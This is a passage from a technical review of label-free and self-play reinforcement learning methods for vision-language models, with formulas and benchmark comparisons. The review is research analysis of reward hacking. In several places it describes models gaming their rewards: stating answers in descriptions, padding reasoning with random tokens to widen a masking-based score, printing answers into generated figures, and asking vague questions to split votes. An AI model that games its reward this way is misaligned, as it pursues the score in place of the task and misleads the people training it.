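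Confidence can be a riskier reward than agreement, partly because it favours the same kind of writing on every question, so its errors tend to share a direction. After controlling for length, the corrected cosine for self-certainty was 0.97 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and between 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models.

The main comparison left out questions with no correct samples, because gold rewards produce no gradient there. Votes can still produce one by rewarding the most common wrong answer. Including these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base left the corrected cosine at 0.985, within the margin of error of 1, but raised the relative misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

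### Why gold answers still finish ahead

Similar updates did not lead to equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with gold answers, on the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, they tested both models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Gain from votes | Gain from gold answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
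| Most frequent of 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Training on votes produced about 90% of the gain on single answers but only about a quarter of the gain on the most frequent answer. The model mostly learned to give, on its first attempt, an answer it could already have found by voting.

Training on votes also corrected some of the model's most frequent answers. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the starting model's most frequent answer was wrong, 13 (about 20%) had a correct one after training. By comparison, 7% changed from wrong to right between two sets of samples from the same trained model. The training data for that run included none of these problems except a few near-duplicates, which did not affect the result, so the corrections must have come from what the model learned on other questions.

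Small errors may explain part of the remaining gap if they build up over many updates. Across nine steps, the vote errors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and their sum grew slightly faster than the sum of unrelated errors would. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly close the gap, so noise within each batch is probably not the main cause.

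The favourable gradients are compatible with the collapses, since Wilson and colleagues measured only the first 20 steps and Shafayat and colleagues saw the decline after several hundred. Shafayat and colleagues also used only 16 questions per step, while Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the gold gradient outweighs the question-specific part only above about 37 to 66 questions. In experiments by He and colleagues, very small mini-batches made the collapse happen sooner, which is consistent with the batch-size explanation. Taking more samples per question also made it happen sooner, which batch size does not explain.

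The two teams also disagree about how often to refresh the labels. Shafayat and colleagues took all their votes from the starting model, and training became more stable with about the same performance. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the starting model delivered 63% of the gold update at step 20, against 98% for fresh votes. Old labels may slow learning but also prevent the model from changing its answers to win later votes. Neither team tested this trade-off directly.

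### Whether a language prior makes errors add up

Wilson and colleagues measured gradients only on text models solving mathematics problems, so applying the result to images is an inference. They expect voting to fail when the same misconception affects many questions, and a language prior could cause this. If a model calls a green banana yellow and says a three-legged dog has four legs, both errors may come from a habit of giving the usual answer without checking the picture. Rewarding that habit on thousands of images would be more like using the rule based on answer length than like rewarding random mistakes.

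The errors could also cancel. Coherence is a property of gradients, and the changes that make "yellow" more likely may have little in common with those that make "four" more likely. The layer analysis in *FADE* suggests a common mechanism, but it covered only ten wrong answers.

The MM-UPT results fit either view. Training on voted answers worked nearly as well as training on gold answers for geometry, where errors often come from a particular diagram or calculation. The drop in performance after training on ThinkLite-11K could come from errors that share a direction. It could also occur because the model is rarely right on those problems, which would make the gradient from gold answers so weak that even unrelated errors can overwhelm it. Results from gold-answer training on the same problems would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Wei and colleagues did not report any.

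A corrected cosine near 1 on a VLM would not settle the question either. Suppose again that 95 of 100 bananas are yellow and that the model usually answers "yellow" for all of them, so that only 5% of the votes are wrong. Even if those errors were 16 times as coherent as the gold gradients, the proposition would give a misdirection of about 0.2 in a very large batch, and with no shrinkage the cosine would still be 0.98. Yet the vote mislabels all five green bananas, which are the only images on which looking at the picture changes the answer. A test would therefore have to compare the gradients separately on images that contradict the usual answer.

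## Testing whether the answer depends on the image

A majority vote gives an answer the same reward whether or not the model used the image. Some methods therefore reward answers that depend on the image, meaning answers that would change if the relevant part of the image changed.

Whether an answer depends on the image is separate from whether it is correct. A model that calls every banana yellow is usually right without using the photograph. A model can also use the photograph and still be wrong, as when it misreads a blurred 7 as a 1. Checking correctness only requires comparing one answer with a gold answer, but checking dependence requires running the model again with the image altered or replaced by a description.

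Training on correctness alone seems to improve reasoning more than perception. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, read 200 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B after GRPO with gold answers, and attributed 67% of them to misread images. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, found that the same kind of training cut a 7B model's perception errors on a set of visual mathematics problems by only 7.6%, but cut its reasoning errors by much more. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, rewarding only the outcome tends to increase reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

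### A description in place of the image

Li and colleagues test dependence by taking the image away. In the version of Vision-SR1 presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, each rollout has four steps:

1. The model receives the image and the question, and writes a description, its reasoning and a final answer, each in its own marked section.
2. It earns an answer reward if the final answer matches the gold answer.
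3. The same model receives the question and the description, without the image, and works out a new answer.
4. It earns a visual reward if the new answer also matches the gold answer.

Both rewards include a small bonus for following the required format:

$$r_{\text{ans}} = \mathbf{1}[a = a^*] + \alpha\, r_{\text{fmt}}, \qquad r_{\text{vis}} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{a} = a^*] + \alpha\, r_{\text{fmt}}$$

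Here $a$ is the answer from the first pass, $\hat{a}$ is the answer from the second pass and $a^*$ is the gold answer. Both rewards depend on $a^*$, so Vision-SR1 cannot train on unlabelled images. Comparing $\hat{a}$ with $a$ instead would remove the need for labels, but it would reward a description that supports a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each reward because a sum would hide which pass had succeeded. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, but only one of them has a description good enough for the second pass. Ignoring the format bonus, the summed rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the rollout with the right answer but a weak description gets an advantage of +0.30. With separate advantages, it gets +1.00 for its answer and −0.58 for its description.

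The two advantages then enter one loss with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i,t}\Big(A^{(i)}_{\text{ans}}\log\pi_\theta(u^{(i)}_t) + A^{(i)}_{\text{vis}}\log\pi_\theta(v^{(i)}_t)\Big)$$

$B$ is the number of rollouts, $u_t$ is a token from the first pass, and $v_t$ is a token from the second. Each pass also has its own KL penalty.

In this formula, the visual advantage does not apply to the description's tokens, because the model writes the description in the first pass. Unless the code differs from the printed loss, the visual reward therefore trains the model to reason from a text description and affects how it writes descriptions only indirectly, through the shared weights. That would fit with Vision-SR1 outperforming answer-only training on most text-only tests.

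### What the visual reward adds

Li and colleagues trained three models on the same labelled examples, with and without the visual reward. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks of visual understanding, mathematics and hallucination.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 41.5 | 44.4 |
| Answer reward, no description | 47.1 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
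| Answer reward, with description | 47.6 | 50.3 | not reported |
| Both rewards (Vision-SR1) | 48.8 | 52.2 | 49.5 |

On the Qwen models, most of the gain comes from the ordinary answer reward. The third row is the closest comparison because it keeps the output format and removes only the visual reward and the separate advantages. Vision-SR1 scores 1.2 points higher than that row at 3B and 1.9 points higher at 7B. About three fifths of the 7B difference comes from VisNumBench, a test of estimating quantities, where the score rises from 35.7 to 43.5. The average gain on the other six benchmarks is 0.8 points, and the score on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, falls from 42.8 to 40.7.

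The ViLP benchmark tests for language priors more directly, by pairing questions with images that fit the usual answer and images that contradict it. Vision-SR1 scored 52.6 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 59.3 with MiMo-VL-7B, each just over a point higher than training without the visual reward or the description. The difference was much larger on OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning, where the Qwen model scored 44.2 with Vision-SR1 and 31.1 without the visual reward or the description.

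Li and colleagues also propose a language shortcut rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, tries to answer each question from the description alone, and the rate is the share of all questions that the trained model answered correctly but Gemini could not. The paper reports average rates of 9.4% with the visual reward and 10.4% without it at 3B, and 9.8% and 10.1% at 7B. However, its figures for the seven benchmarks average 8.4% and 9.1% at 3B, and 8.7% in both cases at 7B. By these recalculated averages, the visual reward made no difference to the larger model's rate.

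The rate can also overcount or undercount shortcuts. The model can still see the image while it reasons in the first pass, so it may use a detail it left out of the description, and this would be wrongly counted as a shortcut. Conversely, if the description of a yellow banana omits its colour, Gemini can still guess "yellow", so a real shortcut goes uncounted.

The second pass adds fairly little overhead because it uses the same model and needs no extra GPU. Twenty training steps on a 7B model took about 13 hours on eight GPUs, about 24% longer than the 10.5 hours for standard GRPO, although the paper also gives the overhead as 10–15%.

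### When the description states the answer

Suppose a chart shows sales by year, the question asks which year was highest, and the right answer is 2019. The model writes that the chart shows rainfall, that its bars are red, and that 2019 is the highest year. The second pass copies "2019" and earns the full visual reward, even though the description gets the subject wrong and may also get the bar color wrong.

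Little in Vision-SR1 prevents this. The format reward checks only the layout. The prompt asks for a description "detailed enough that can lead to the correct answer", and neither it nor the prompt for the second pass forbids stating that answer. The order of the output gives some protection, because the model has to write the description before it reasons. To include the answer to a multi-step problem, it would have to calculate inside the description, though no rule forbids that.

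The training data help only partly. Gold answers ensure that a description stating the wrong year gets no reward, and about 30% of the examples are mathematics problems, where the answer is often not visible in the picture. But for a question about a colour or a count, an honest description has to contain the answer. Whenever a description contains the answer, the visual reward mostly repeats the answer reward and does not check the other details. A description with no useful evidence can also pass if the question is easy to guess. Filtering out questions that can be answered without the image would reduce this problem.

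Miao and colleagues call this failure answer shortcutting, and their method, PRCO, tries to block it. One model plays both an observer, which describes the evidence relevant to a question, and a solver, which answers. The observer's prompt forbids giving the final answer or doing any calculation. A separate model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, then reads the question and the description and decides whether the answer has leaked. The reward for description $c_k$ is

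$$r_k = \big(1 - L(q, c_k)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{8}\sum_{g=1}^{8}\mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_{k,g} = a^*]$$

where $L$ is 1 if the checker finds a leak and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{a}_{k,g}$ is one of eight answers that the solver bases on the description. A description that leads to six right answers earns 0.75, or nothing if it leaks. This reward applies directly to the description's own tokens.

Removing the leak checker lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 49.63 to 48.68. The score on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, fell by 6.1 points, while scores on two other benchmarks rose slightly. Miao and colleagues report that without the checker, the observer is more likely to state the answer, but they don't give a rate. The checker doesn't receive the image, so it can reject "2019 is the highest" but can't detect when the observer describes a chart of sales as a chart of rainfall.

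Miao and colleagues checked how often the reward is right by having GPT-5.5, which could see the image, rate four descriptions for each of 200 training questions. The reward and GPT-5.5 ranked 73.5% of description pairs in the same order, which is clearly better than chance, though GPT-5.5 can also be wrong.

PRCO's test is weaker than Vision-SR1's in one respect, because the solver works without the image only for the first 40 of 200 steps. After that it receives the image, so it can succeed even with a poor description. Withholding the image for all 200 steps makes the test stricter, but it lowered the average score by 1.89 points. Some diagrams are hard to put into words, and a solver that never receives them is trained less on using them.

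Asking several questions about the same description is another way to make the test harder to cheat. *CapRL* (2025) rewards a caption according to how well a separate text-only model can answer multiple-choice questions from it, and *CapRL++* (2026) extends this to video. A caption can no longer score well by stating a single answer, although false details that no question covers still aren't penalized. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) instead has an outside model write the caption and trains the VLM to respond to the image as it would to that caption, so mistakes in the caption can distort the training.

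### Masking most of the image

PAPO, the method from Wang and colleagues, avoids descriptions altogether. The model first writes a response $o$ to the question $q$ with the full image $I$ in view. PAPO then blacks out about 60% of the image in small random patches and computes how probable the same response would have been:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})}, \qquad K = \rho - \log\rho - 1$$

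Training adds $\gamma K$ to the GRPO objective, with $\gamma$ between 0.01 and 0.02. This term rewards responses whose probability changes when most of the image is removed. Computing $K$ requires no labels, but the rest of the objective still rewards responses that match the gold answers.

For the banana question, suppose "green" has probability 0.60 with the full image and 0.05 with the masked one. Then $\rho$ is 12 and $K$ is about 8.5. If the banana is yellow instead, and "yellow" has probability 0.95 with the full image and 0.90 with the masked one, $K$ is only about 0.0015. Both answers are correct, but the term encourages only the one the prior would not have predicted.

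The term measures how much the image changes the probability of a response, not whether the change is an improvement. $K$ is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and it rises to 0.31 if the full image doubles the probability of a response and to 0.19 if it halves it. PAPO applies the term to both correct and incorrect rollouts, so only the reward based on gold answers favours reading the image correctly.

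Models can exploit this gap. When Wang and colleagues trained the 7B model with $\gamma = 0.02$ and no further safeguard, it began to fill its reasoning with unrelated words and numbers. This plausibly widens the gap because normal text is predictable from the preceding words even without the image, while random tokens leave more room for the two probabilities to differ. With $\gamma = 0.04$, the 3B model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary GRPO. Blacking out the whole image made the model collapse sooner, and Wang and colleagues argue that it teaches the model to attend to an image regardless of its content.

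To discourage random text, the method penalizes the entropy of the model's predictions with both the full and the masked image. With this penalty, the 7B model averaged 61.7% over nine test sets, compared with 58.8% for GRPO. The gain was larger on the four sets that depend most on the image, where the average rose from 54.1% to 59.4%. Three quarters of that gain came from counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

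PAPO's largest reported gain needs a similar correction. When Wang and colleagues added their term to DAPO (a variant of GRPO, not the problem set mentioned earlier), the 7B model's average rose from 55.0% to 63.2%. But the DAPO baseline had collapsed during training. Adding only an entropy penalty to the baseline raised its average to 62.3%, so about 0.9 points of the gain can be attributed to the comparison with the masked image.

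PAPO did not seem to make the model rely more on irrelevant images in a test that paired text-only questions with pictures of random noise. The 7B model scored 50.6% after PAPO and 50.8% after GRPO. PAPO's extra computation made each training step 42% longer for the 7B model and 19% longer for the 3B model.

Miao and colleagues tested released versions of Vision-SR1 and PAPO alongside their own GRPO and DAPO runs. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks.

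| Model | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL before training | 34.9 | 42.5 |
| GRPO | 38.0 | 45.5 |
| Vision-SR1 | 38.8 | 44.9 |
| PAPO added to GRPO | 38.2 | 44.7 |
| DAPO | 41.2 | 47.4 |
| PAPO added to DAPO | 40.9 | 46.2 |
| PRCO | 42.5 | 49.6 |

Vision-SR1 and PAPO slightly outperform GRPO at 3B but fall behind it at 7B, and PAPO is behind DAPO at both sizes. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Vision-SR1 trained on different data and Miao and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method. Sampling may also matter, since Miao and colleagues took the model's most likely token at every step, while Wang and colleagues averaged over eight random samples. An entropy penalty makes random samples less erratic, so it could raise the averaged score without improving the model's most likely answer.

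### Enlarging or blurring one region

Random masking shows whether the image matters at all, but not which part the model overlooks. Venkatraman, Thawakar and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Before Supervision*, look for specific regions that a model could read but doesn't use. Their method, CVPD, has the model write a question about a small detail in an unlabelled image, together with a short answer. It then compares the model's predictions $p$ in three conditions: with the full image, with an enlarged crop of one region, and with the full image after blurring that region. CVPD keeps a region if it meets three conditions:

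$$D(p_{\text{crop}}, p_{\text{full}}) \ge 0.05, \qquad D(p_{\text{blur}}, p_{\text{full}}) \le 0.05, \qquad H(p_{\text{crop}}) < H(p_{\text{full}})$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and $H$ is the entropy of the first answer token. In words, zooming in must change the prediction and make it more certain, while blurring the region must leave it almost unchanged. Suppose a question is about a small shop sign, and the model predicts "bakery" from the street scene. If it still predicts "bakery" when the sign is blurred, but confidently predicts "bank" from the crop, then it was not using the sign.

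The candidate regions come from boxes the model proposes and from two regular grids. Most of the retained regions came from the grids, which makes sense because a model is unlikely to propose a region it tends to overlook. About 2,590 of the 15,000 images had a region that met all three conditions.

CVPD then trains the model on the full image without any reward or gold answer. Its loss for each token is

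$$\mathcal{L}_t = D(\pi_+, \pi_s) + 0.5\,\max\big(0,\; 0.1 + D(\pi_+, \pi_s) - D(\pi_-, \pi_s)\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_s \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The model in training, $\pi_s$, receives the full image. The teachers $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are slowly updated copies of it that receive the crop and the blurred image. The first term pulls the model toward $\pi_+$'s prediction from the crop, the second pushes it to be closer to that prediction than to $\pi_-$'s prediction from the blurred image, and the last keeps it near the original model. If the model ignored images, all three views would give the same predictions and the first term would be zero. The second term would still add 0.05 per token to the loss, so it discourages the model from ignoring images.

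With Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 86.4% on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and from 60.3% to 63.6% on fine-grained perception in MMStar. VisPlay, trained on the same base model, reached 83.0% on OCRBench and 60.7% on MMStar fine-grained perception. When Venkatraman and colleagues used random regions instead of selected ones, the OCRBench score was 83.8%, so the selection accounts for most of the gain. Removing the term that involves the blurred image gave 84.1%.

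The three conditions measure change and confidence, not whether the prediction is correct. If a branch covers part of the sign, the model might confidently read "bark" from the crop. The region would still qualify, and training would teach the model to give that misreading from the full image. A crop can also remove context, such as the mirror frame that shows one of two mugs is a reflection. Venkatraman and colleagues do not report how often the prediction from the crop is correct, so the error rate of their signal is unknown.

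## Models that write their own questions about images

CVPD has the model write questions about images but doesn't train it to write better ones. VisPlay trains both a questioner and a solver, which start as copies of the same VLM. It has no gold answers, so the rewards for both depend on how much the solver's sampled answers agree.

### One round of VisPlay

A round trains the two copies in turn:

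1. The questioner writes eight questions about an image.
2. The solver, which stays fixed for now, answers each question several times. The share of samples that give the most frequent answer is $c$.
3. Each question earns a reward that depends on $c$, and GRPO updates the questioner.
4. The updated questioner, now fixed, writes new questions. The solver votes on the answers, and only questions with $c$ between 0.25 and 0.75 go into the training set.
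5. GRPO trains the solver on these questions, with the voted answers as pseudo-labels.

The questioner's prompt asks for exactly one question that requires analysis or reasoning, not just description. The question can be multiple choice, or its answer can be a number or a continuous value such as a measurement or a coordinate. The solver's prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and a short final answer in a box, where a program can extract it.

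The reward for a question is

$$r = \mathbf{1}_{\text{valid}} \cdot \max\Big(0,\; 1 - |2c - 1| - \lambda \frac{|C|}{8}\Big)$$

The first factor is 0 if the output breaks the required format. The uncertainty term $1 - |2c - 1|$ reaches its maximum of 1 at $c = 0.5$, falls to 0.2 at $c = 0.9$, and is 0 when the answers are unanimous. The filter in step 4 also selects for uncertainty, because the term is at least 0.5 exactly when $c$ is between 0.25 and 0.75.

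The last term penalises repetition. $C$ is the cluster of similar questions that a question belongs to, where similarity is measured by BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share. If $\lambda$ were 1 and four of the eight questions were near-copies, each of the four would lose 0.5. The penalty covers only repetition among questions about the same image, so a questioner that asked the same counting question once about every image would lose very little.

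### The best-paid questions have the least reliable labels

In the earlier example of a photograph of one mug and its reflection, the solver answers 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The most common answer has a share of 0.6, so the questioner's reward is 0.8 before the penalty. The question passes the filter, and the solver trains on the wrong count, 2. If the mug stood alone and nine of ten samples gave the right count, the reward would be 0.2 and the filter would drop the question.

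Suppose a voted answer is right about as often as its share of the samples suggests. The questions with the highest reward would then have wrong labels half the time, and the filter would remove the labels most likely to be right.

Some disagreement among rollouts is useful because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group with equal rewards. But as agreement rises, VisPlay's reward for the questioner falls faster than the solver's learning signal. When a share $c$ of the rollouts match the label, the average size of the advantages is $2\sqrt{c(1-c)}$, which falls 40%, from 1 at $c = 0.5$ to 0.6 at $c = 0.9$. The questioner's reward falls 80% over the same range. A reward that fell more slowly could trade some of the learning signal for more reliable labels.

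He and colleagues estimated how often the labels were right. The questioner from each round wrote questions about the same 200 images, and an outside model, ChatGLM-Flash, supplied the reference answers.

| Questions written in | Starting model, accuracy (%) | Solver after round 3, accuracy (%) | Voted labels, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 39.0 | 49.0 | 72.0 |
| Round 2 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 65.0 |
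| Round 3 | 36.0 | 45.0 | 61.0 |

The labels were right far more often than the starting model's own answers, which helps explain why the solver improved on all three sets. But the labels' accuracy fell by 11 points in three rounds. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions became harder. That can be only part of the reason, because the two fixed models in the table lost only 3 and 4 points on the same questions. Votes can become less accurate faster than single answers do if the wrong answers increasingly agree, and a reward for splitting the solver's answers does not prevent this. With about 200 questions per set, the margin of error on the 11-point fall is about 9 points.

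It is also unclear how much the questioner's training contributes. The VisPlay paper also reports results for solvers trained on questions from an untrained questioner. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scores on the seven benchmarks average 39.4 with the untrained questioner and 45.6 after one full round of VisPlay. With the 7B model, the untrained questioner gives the higher average, 46.1 compared with 44.0, and VisPlay moves ahead only in the third round, with 49.9. These are plain averages of the printed scores. The paper's own averages for the untrained questioner are much lower and do not match its individual scores.

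### Other rewards for the same roles

Three related systems change the rewards for each role. *EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces both of VisPlay's rewards with smoother ones. *iReasoner* (Sunil, Venmathimaran and Kavitha, 2026) keeps EvoLMM's questioner and also rewards the solver for reasoning steps that agree. *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts without any images. The questioner describes a figure, and a third copy of the model, the coder, writes the code that draws it.

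| System | Images supplied | Questioner earns most when | Solver is rewarded for | Questioner's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | 47,000, mixed | The top answer has half the samples and the question is unlike the others | Matching the vote | One reasoning question of three permitted types |
| EvoLMM | About 6,000 charts and diagrams | The answers have moderate entropy | The share of samples with its answer, less a length penalty | Not published |
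| iReasoner | 2,500 charts and diagrams | As in EvoLMM | As in EvoLMM, plus similar reasoning steps | Not published |
| MM-Zero | None | The solver answers an easy question as intended but splits on a hard one | Matching the vote (90%) and format (10%) | Design a figure rich in data, with an easy and a hard question |

### Entropy instead of the winning share

EvoLMM draws five answers to each question and computes their entropy $H$, which depends on the whole spread of answers, not only on the winner's share. The rewards for the questioner and the solver are

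$$r_{\text{q}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(H - 0.9)^2}{2 \cdot 0.35^2}\right), \qquad r_{\text{s}} = p^{0.7}\left(1 - 0.1\,\max\Big(0, \frac{w - 6}{6}\Big)\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of samples that give the same answer as the one being scored, and $w$ is the number of words before the final answer. The next table compares the questioner's reward with VisPlay's for every way that five answers can split, leaving out VisPlay's repetition penalty.

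| Split of five answers | $H$ | EvoLMM | VisPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.8 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.47 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 0.4 |

EvoLMM gives a much lower reward when the answers scatter, which often means that a question has no clear answer. In one of the paper's examples, from early in training, the questioner wrote "Count the shapes" for a bar chart, and the solver answered 2, D, Yes, C and 2. In another, from late in training, it asked which labelled vertex of a diagram one can reach from vertex P without crossing a diagonal edge, and four of the five answers were R. The vague question gets a reward of 0.47 and the precise one 0.52. VisPlay's formula would give them 0.8 and 0.4, so the vague question would get twice the reward. EvoLMM's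 entropy-based reward removes that advantage but scores the two questions almost equally. Thawakar and colleagues still found vague questions in their results, such as "Which trend is overall the most stable?"

When the solver's answers split three to two, EvoLMM gives the majority answer a reward of about 0.70 and the minority answer 0.53, before any length penalty. A majority vote would give them 1 and 0. EvoLMM also compares each reward with a running average over earlier questions, so a unanimous answer, which earns 1, still becomes more likely. GRPO would not reinforce a unanimous answer. The solver can therefore become more certain even on questions where it always gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.

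As printed, the length penalty halves the reward at 36 words of reasoning and reduces it to zero at 66, which leaves little room to work through a problem with several steps.

Thawakar and colleagues argue that votes are too unstable for images, because early answers vary so much that most earn no reward. Their version with a vote reward lost accuracy on five of eight benchmarks, while the graded reward improved all eight. This doesn't show that votes fail in general, since VisPlay trains on votes with GRPO. With three samples, the reward was noisy and the questions became vague. With twelve, the solver's answers became almost identical, and the questioner moved to excessively hard questions to keep the entropy up. Training all the weights instead of LoRA adapters (small added weights) sometimes led the questioner to repeat itself.

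### Agreement between reasoning steps

Rewards based on final answers treat sound reasoning and lucky reasoning alike. Sunil and colleagues try to separate them without gold answers. They take the samples that gave the most frequent answer, split each one's reasoning into numbered steps, and turn every step into a vector $e_{i,j}$, for step $j$ of sample $i$. The average vector for step $j$ is $\mu_j$, and the added reward is

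$$r_i^{\text{step}} = \left(\frac{n}{5}\right)^{\gamma} \sum_j w_j \cos(e_{i,j}, \mu_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples that gave the top answer, so a narrow majority counts for less. The weights $w_j$ shrink with each step because early steps usually describe what is in the image. Training starts with the answer reward alone, then raises the weight on the step reward to as much as 0.7.

The measure can miss contradictions between steps. Each step's vector is an average of the vectors that the model assigns to individual tokens before any processing, and an average ignores order. "Bar A is taller than bar B" and "bar B is taller than bar A" therefore get nearly the same vector, even though they contradict each other. Steps can also agree because every sample misreads the image in the same way. Sunil and colleagues acknowledge that the method may then reinforce reasoning that is consistent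 but wrong.

iReasoner's figures on label accuracy look much better than VisPlay's. The most frequent answer was right in about 76% of the first 1,000 training steps, 86% of the next 1,000 and 93% of the last 500. However, the model wrote the questions itself about images stripped of their annotations, and Sunil and colleagues don't explain where the correct answers for this check came from. The comparison is also uneven because VisPlay's filter discards every question on which the solver's answers largely agree, and iReasoner has no such filter. The rise to 93% is therefore weak evidence that rewarding similar steps prevents the decline seen in VisPlay.

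In the ablation, the step reward alone barely improved on the starting model. Adding it to the answer reward raised six of eight benchmark scores by 0.4 to 1.2 points and lowered the other two, ChartQA by 0.9 points and MathVista by 0.7.

### Drawing the images as well

The prompt for MM-Zero's questioner is longer and gives it the role of an "expert Visual Content Designer". The questioner must choose a type of figure, such as a chart, map, table or geometric diagram, and describe it in detail, with at least three complicating features, such as several data series or a second panel. It then writes an easy question, whose answer can be read directly from the figure, and a hard one, which requires several steps and at least one value from the figure.

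The coder receives the description and the questions with their short answers, and writes four versions of the figure as SVG, a text format for drawings. The solver answers both questions five times for each version that renders. The questioner's reward averages the following over the four versions, with zero for a version that fails to render:

$$\min(s, 0.5) + \min(c, 1 - c)$$

Here $s$ is the share of answers to the easy question that match the questioner's intended answer, and $c$ is the share of answers to the hard question that match the most common answer. Other terms penalise hard questions that turn out to be too easy and figure types that make up more than half of a batch, and reward descriptions and questions that differ from the rest. A proposal in the wrong format gets −1.

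The easy question improves on a pure vote because its answer is set before the figure is drawn. If the solver gives that answer, the figure probably contains what the description specified. The solver trains on the hard question, whose label still comes from a vote even though the figure's code contains the exact values.

The coder's reward is 1 for a figure that renders, plus up to 1 for the easy question and up to 0.5 for the hard one, minus small deductions for errors. Its prompt requires the figure to contain the data for the easy answer, which the coder can satisfy most simply by printing the answer in the figure.

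Li and colleagues saw this happen when they removed the cap of 0.5 on $s$ from the questioner's reward. Suppose that a plainer figure raises $s$ from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the second term from 0.5 to 0.2. Without the cap, the change increases the reward from 1.1 to 1.2. With the cap, the reward falls from 1.0 to 0.7. In the uncapped runs, more and more figures displayed the answers as text, and Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.0 points on average over three rounds, compared with 3.4 in the main experiment. The cap reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Some first-round figures in the main experiment also had answers written into them, and the coder's own reward has no cap.

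Removing the penalty for overused types of figure hurt performance more. The average score rose from 50.3 to 51.7 in the first round, then fell to 49.4 by the third. Li and colleagues looked at ten samples from the later rounds and found that the figures had drifted toward a few types that are easy to render, such as histograms. Accuracy on ChartQA, a test about charts, fell from 76.6% to 68.8%, so training on a narrow range of charts made the model worse at reading charts in general.

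### How RISE responds to three failures

RISE, which appeared in May 2026, starts from the problems that Xu and colleagues saw when they ran this kind of loop on photographs and other existing images. The roles switched too slowly, the questions got worse, and the questioner drifted toward counting and mathematics. The last two problems have the same cause. Questions that ask for an estimate of a quantity or physical value from a single image get scattered answers, which bring the winning answer's share down toward one half. The questioner can therefore raise its reward by asking about things that can't be determined from the image.

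RISE's questioner has to name one of six skills for each question: coarse perception, fine-grained perception, instance reasoning, logical reasoning, math and counting, or science and technology. The prompt also asks for a question with a short, unique and verifiable answer. The reward is −1 for a wrong format and otherwise

$$r = \min(c, 1 - c) + 0.2\,v + 0.2\,\max\Big(0, \frac{\bar{n} - n_k}{\bar{n}}\Big)$$

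The difficulty score $\min(c, 1-c)$, which MM-Zero also uses, is half of VisPlay's uncertainty reward, since $1 - |2c - 1|$ equals $2c$ below $c = 0.5$ and $2(1-c)$ above it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so halving every reward has no effect, and halving this score only changes its weight relative to the two bonuses. RISE therefore favors even splits just as VisPlay does, and relies on its other parts to handle the effects.

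In the coarser scheme, the questioner trains for 20 steps against a fixed solver, and then the solver trains for 20 steps on the resulting questions. RISE switches between them every five steps, so each role adapts to a more recent version of the other.

**A quality supervisor.** The current solver also acts as a judge, with two separate prompts. With the first, it checks whether the question is well posed, answerable from the image alone and correctly labelled with its skill, under instructions not to solve it. A yes sets $v$ to 1. With the second, it sees the voted answer and judges whether that answer is correct. The solver trains only on questions that pass both checks and have a winning share between 0.3 and 0.8.

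RISE gives a question a bonus only if $n_k$, the number of recent questions labelled with its skill $k$, is below $\bar{n}$, the average over the six skills. If the average is 100 and only 25 questions tested logical reasoning, a new logical reasoning question earns a bonus of $0.2 \times (1 - 25/100) = 0.15$. To stop the questioner from labelling counting questions as other skills, the judge's prompt forbids questions that depend mainly on counting under any skill other than math and counting. RISE also draws about equal numbers of questions from each skill for the solver's training set.

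The validity bonus is too small to ensure that valid questions earn more than invalid ones. With no skill bonus, an invalid question that splits the answers evenly earns 0.5, while a valid one with a winning share of 0.8 earns 0.4. A valid question earns at least 0.5 only if its winning share is between 0.3 and 0.7. The supervisor's filtering of questions before the solver trains on them is therefore a stronger safeguard than the bonus.

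### What each part of RISE contributes

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different combinations of these parts. The table shows the average score over seven benchmarks, weighted by benchmark size. Before this training, the model scored 48.2.

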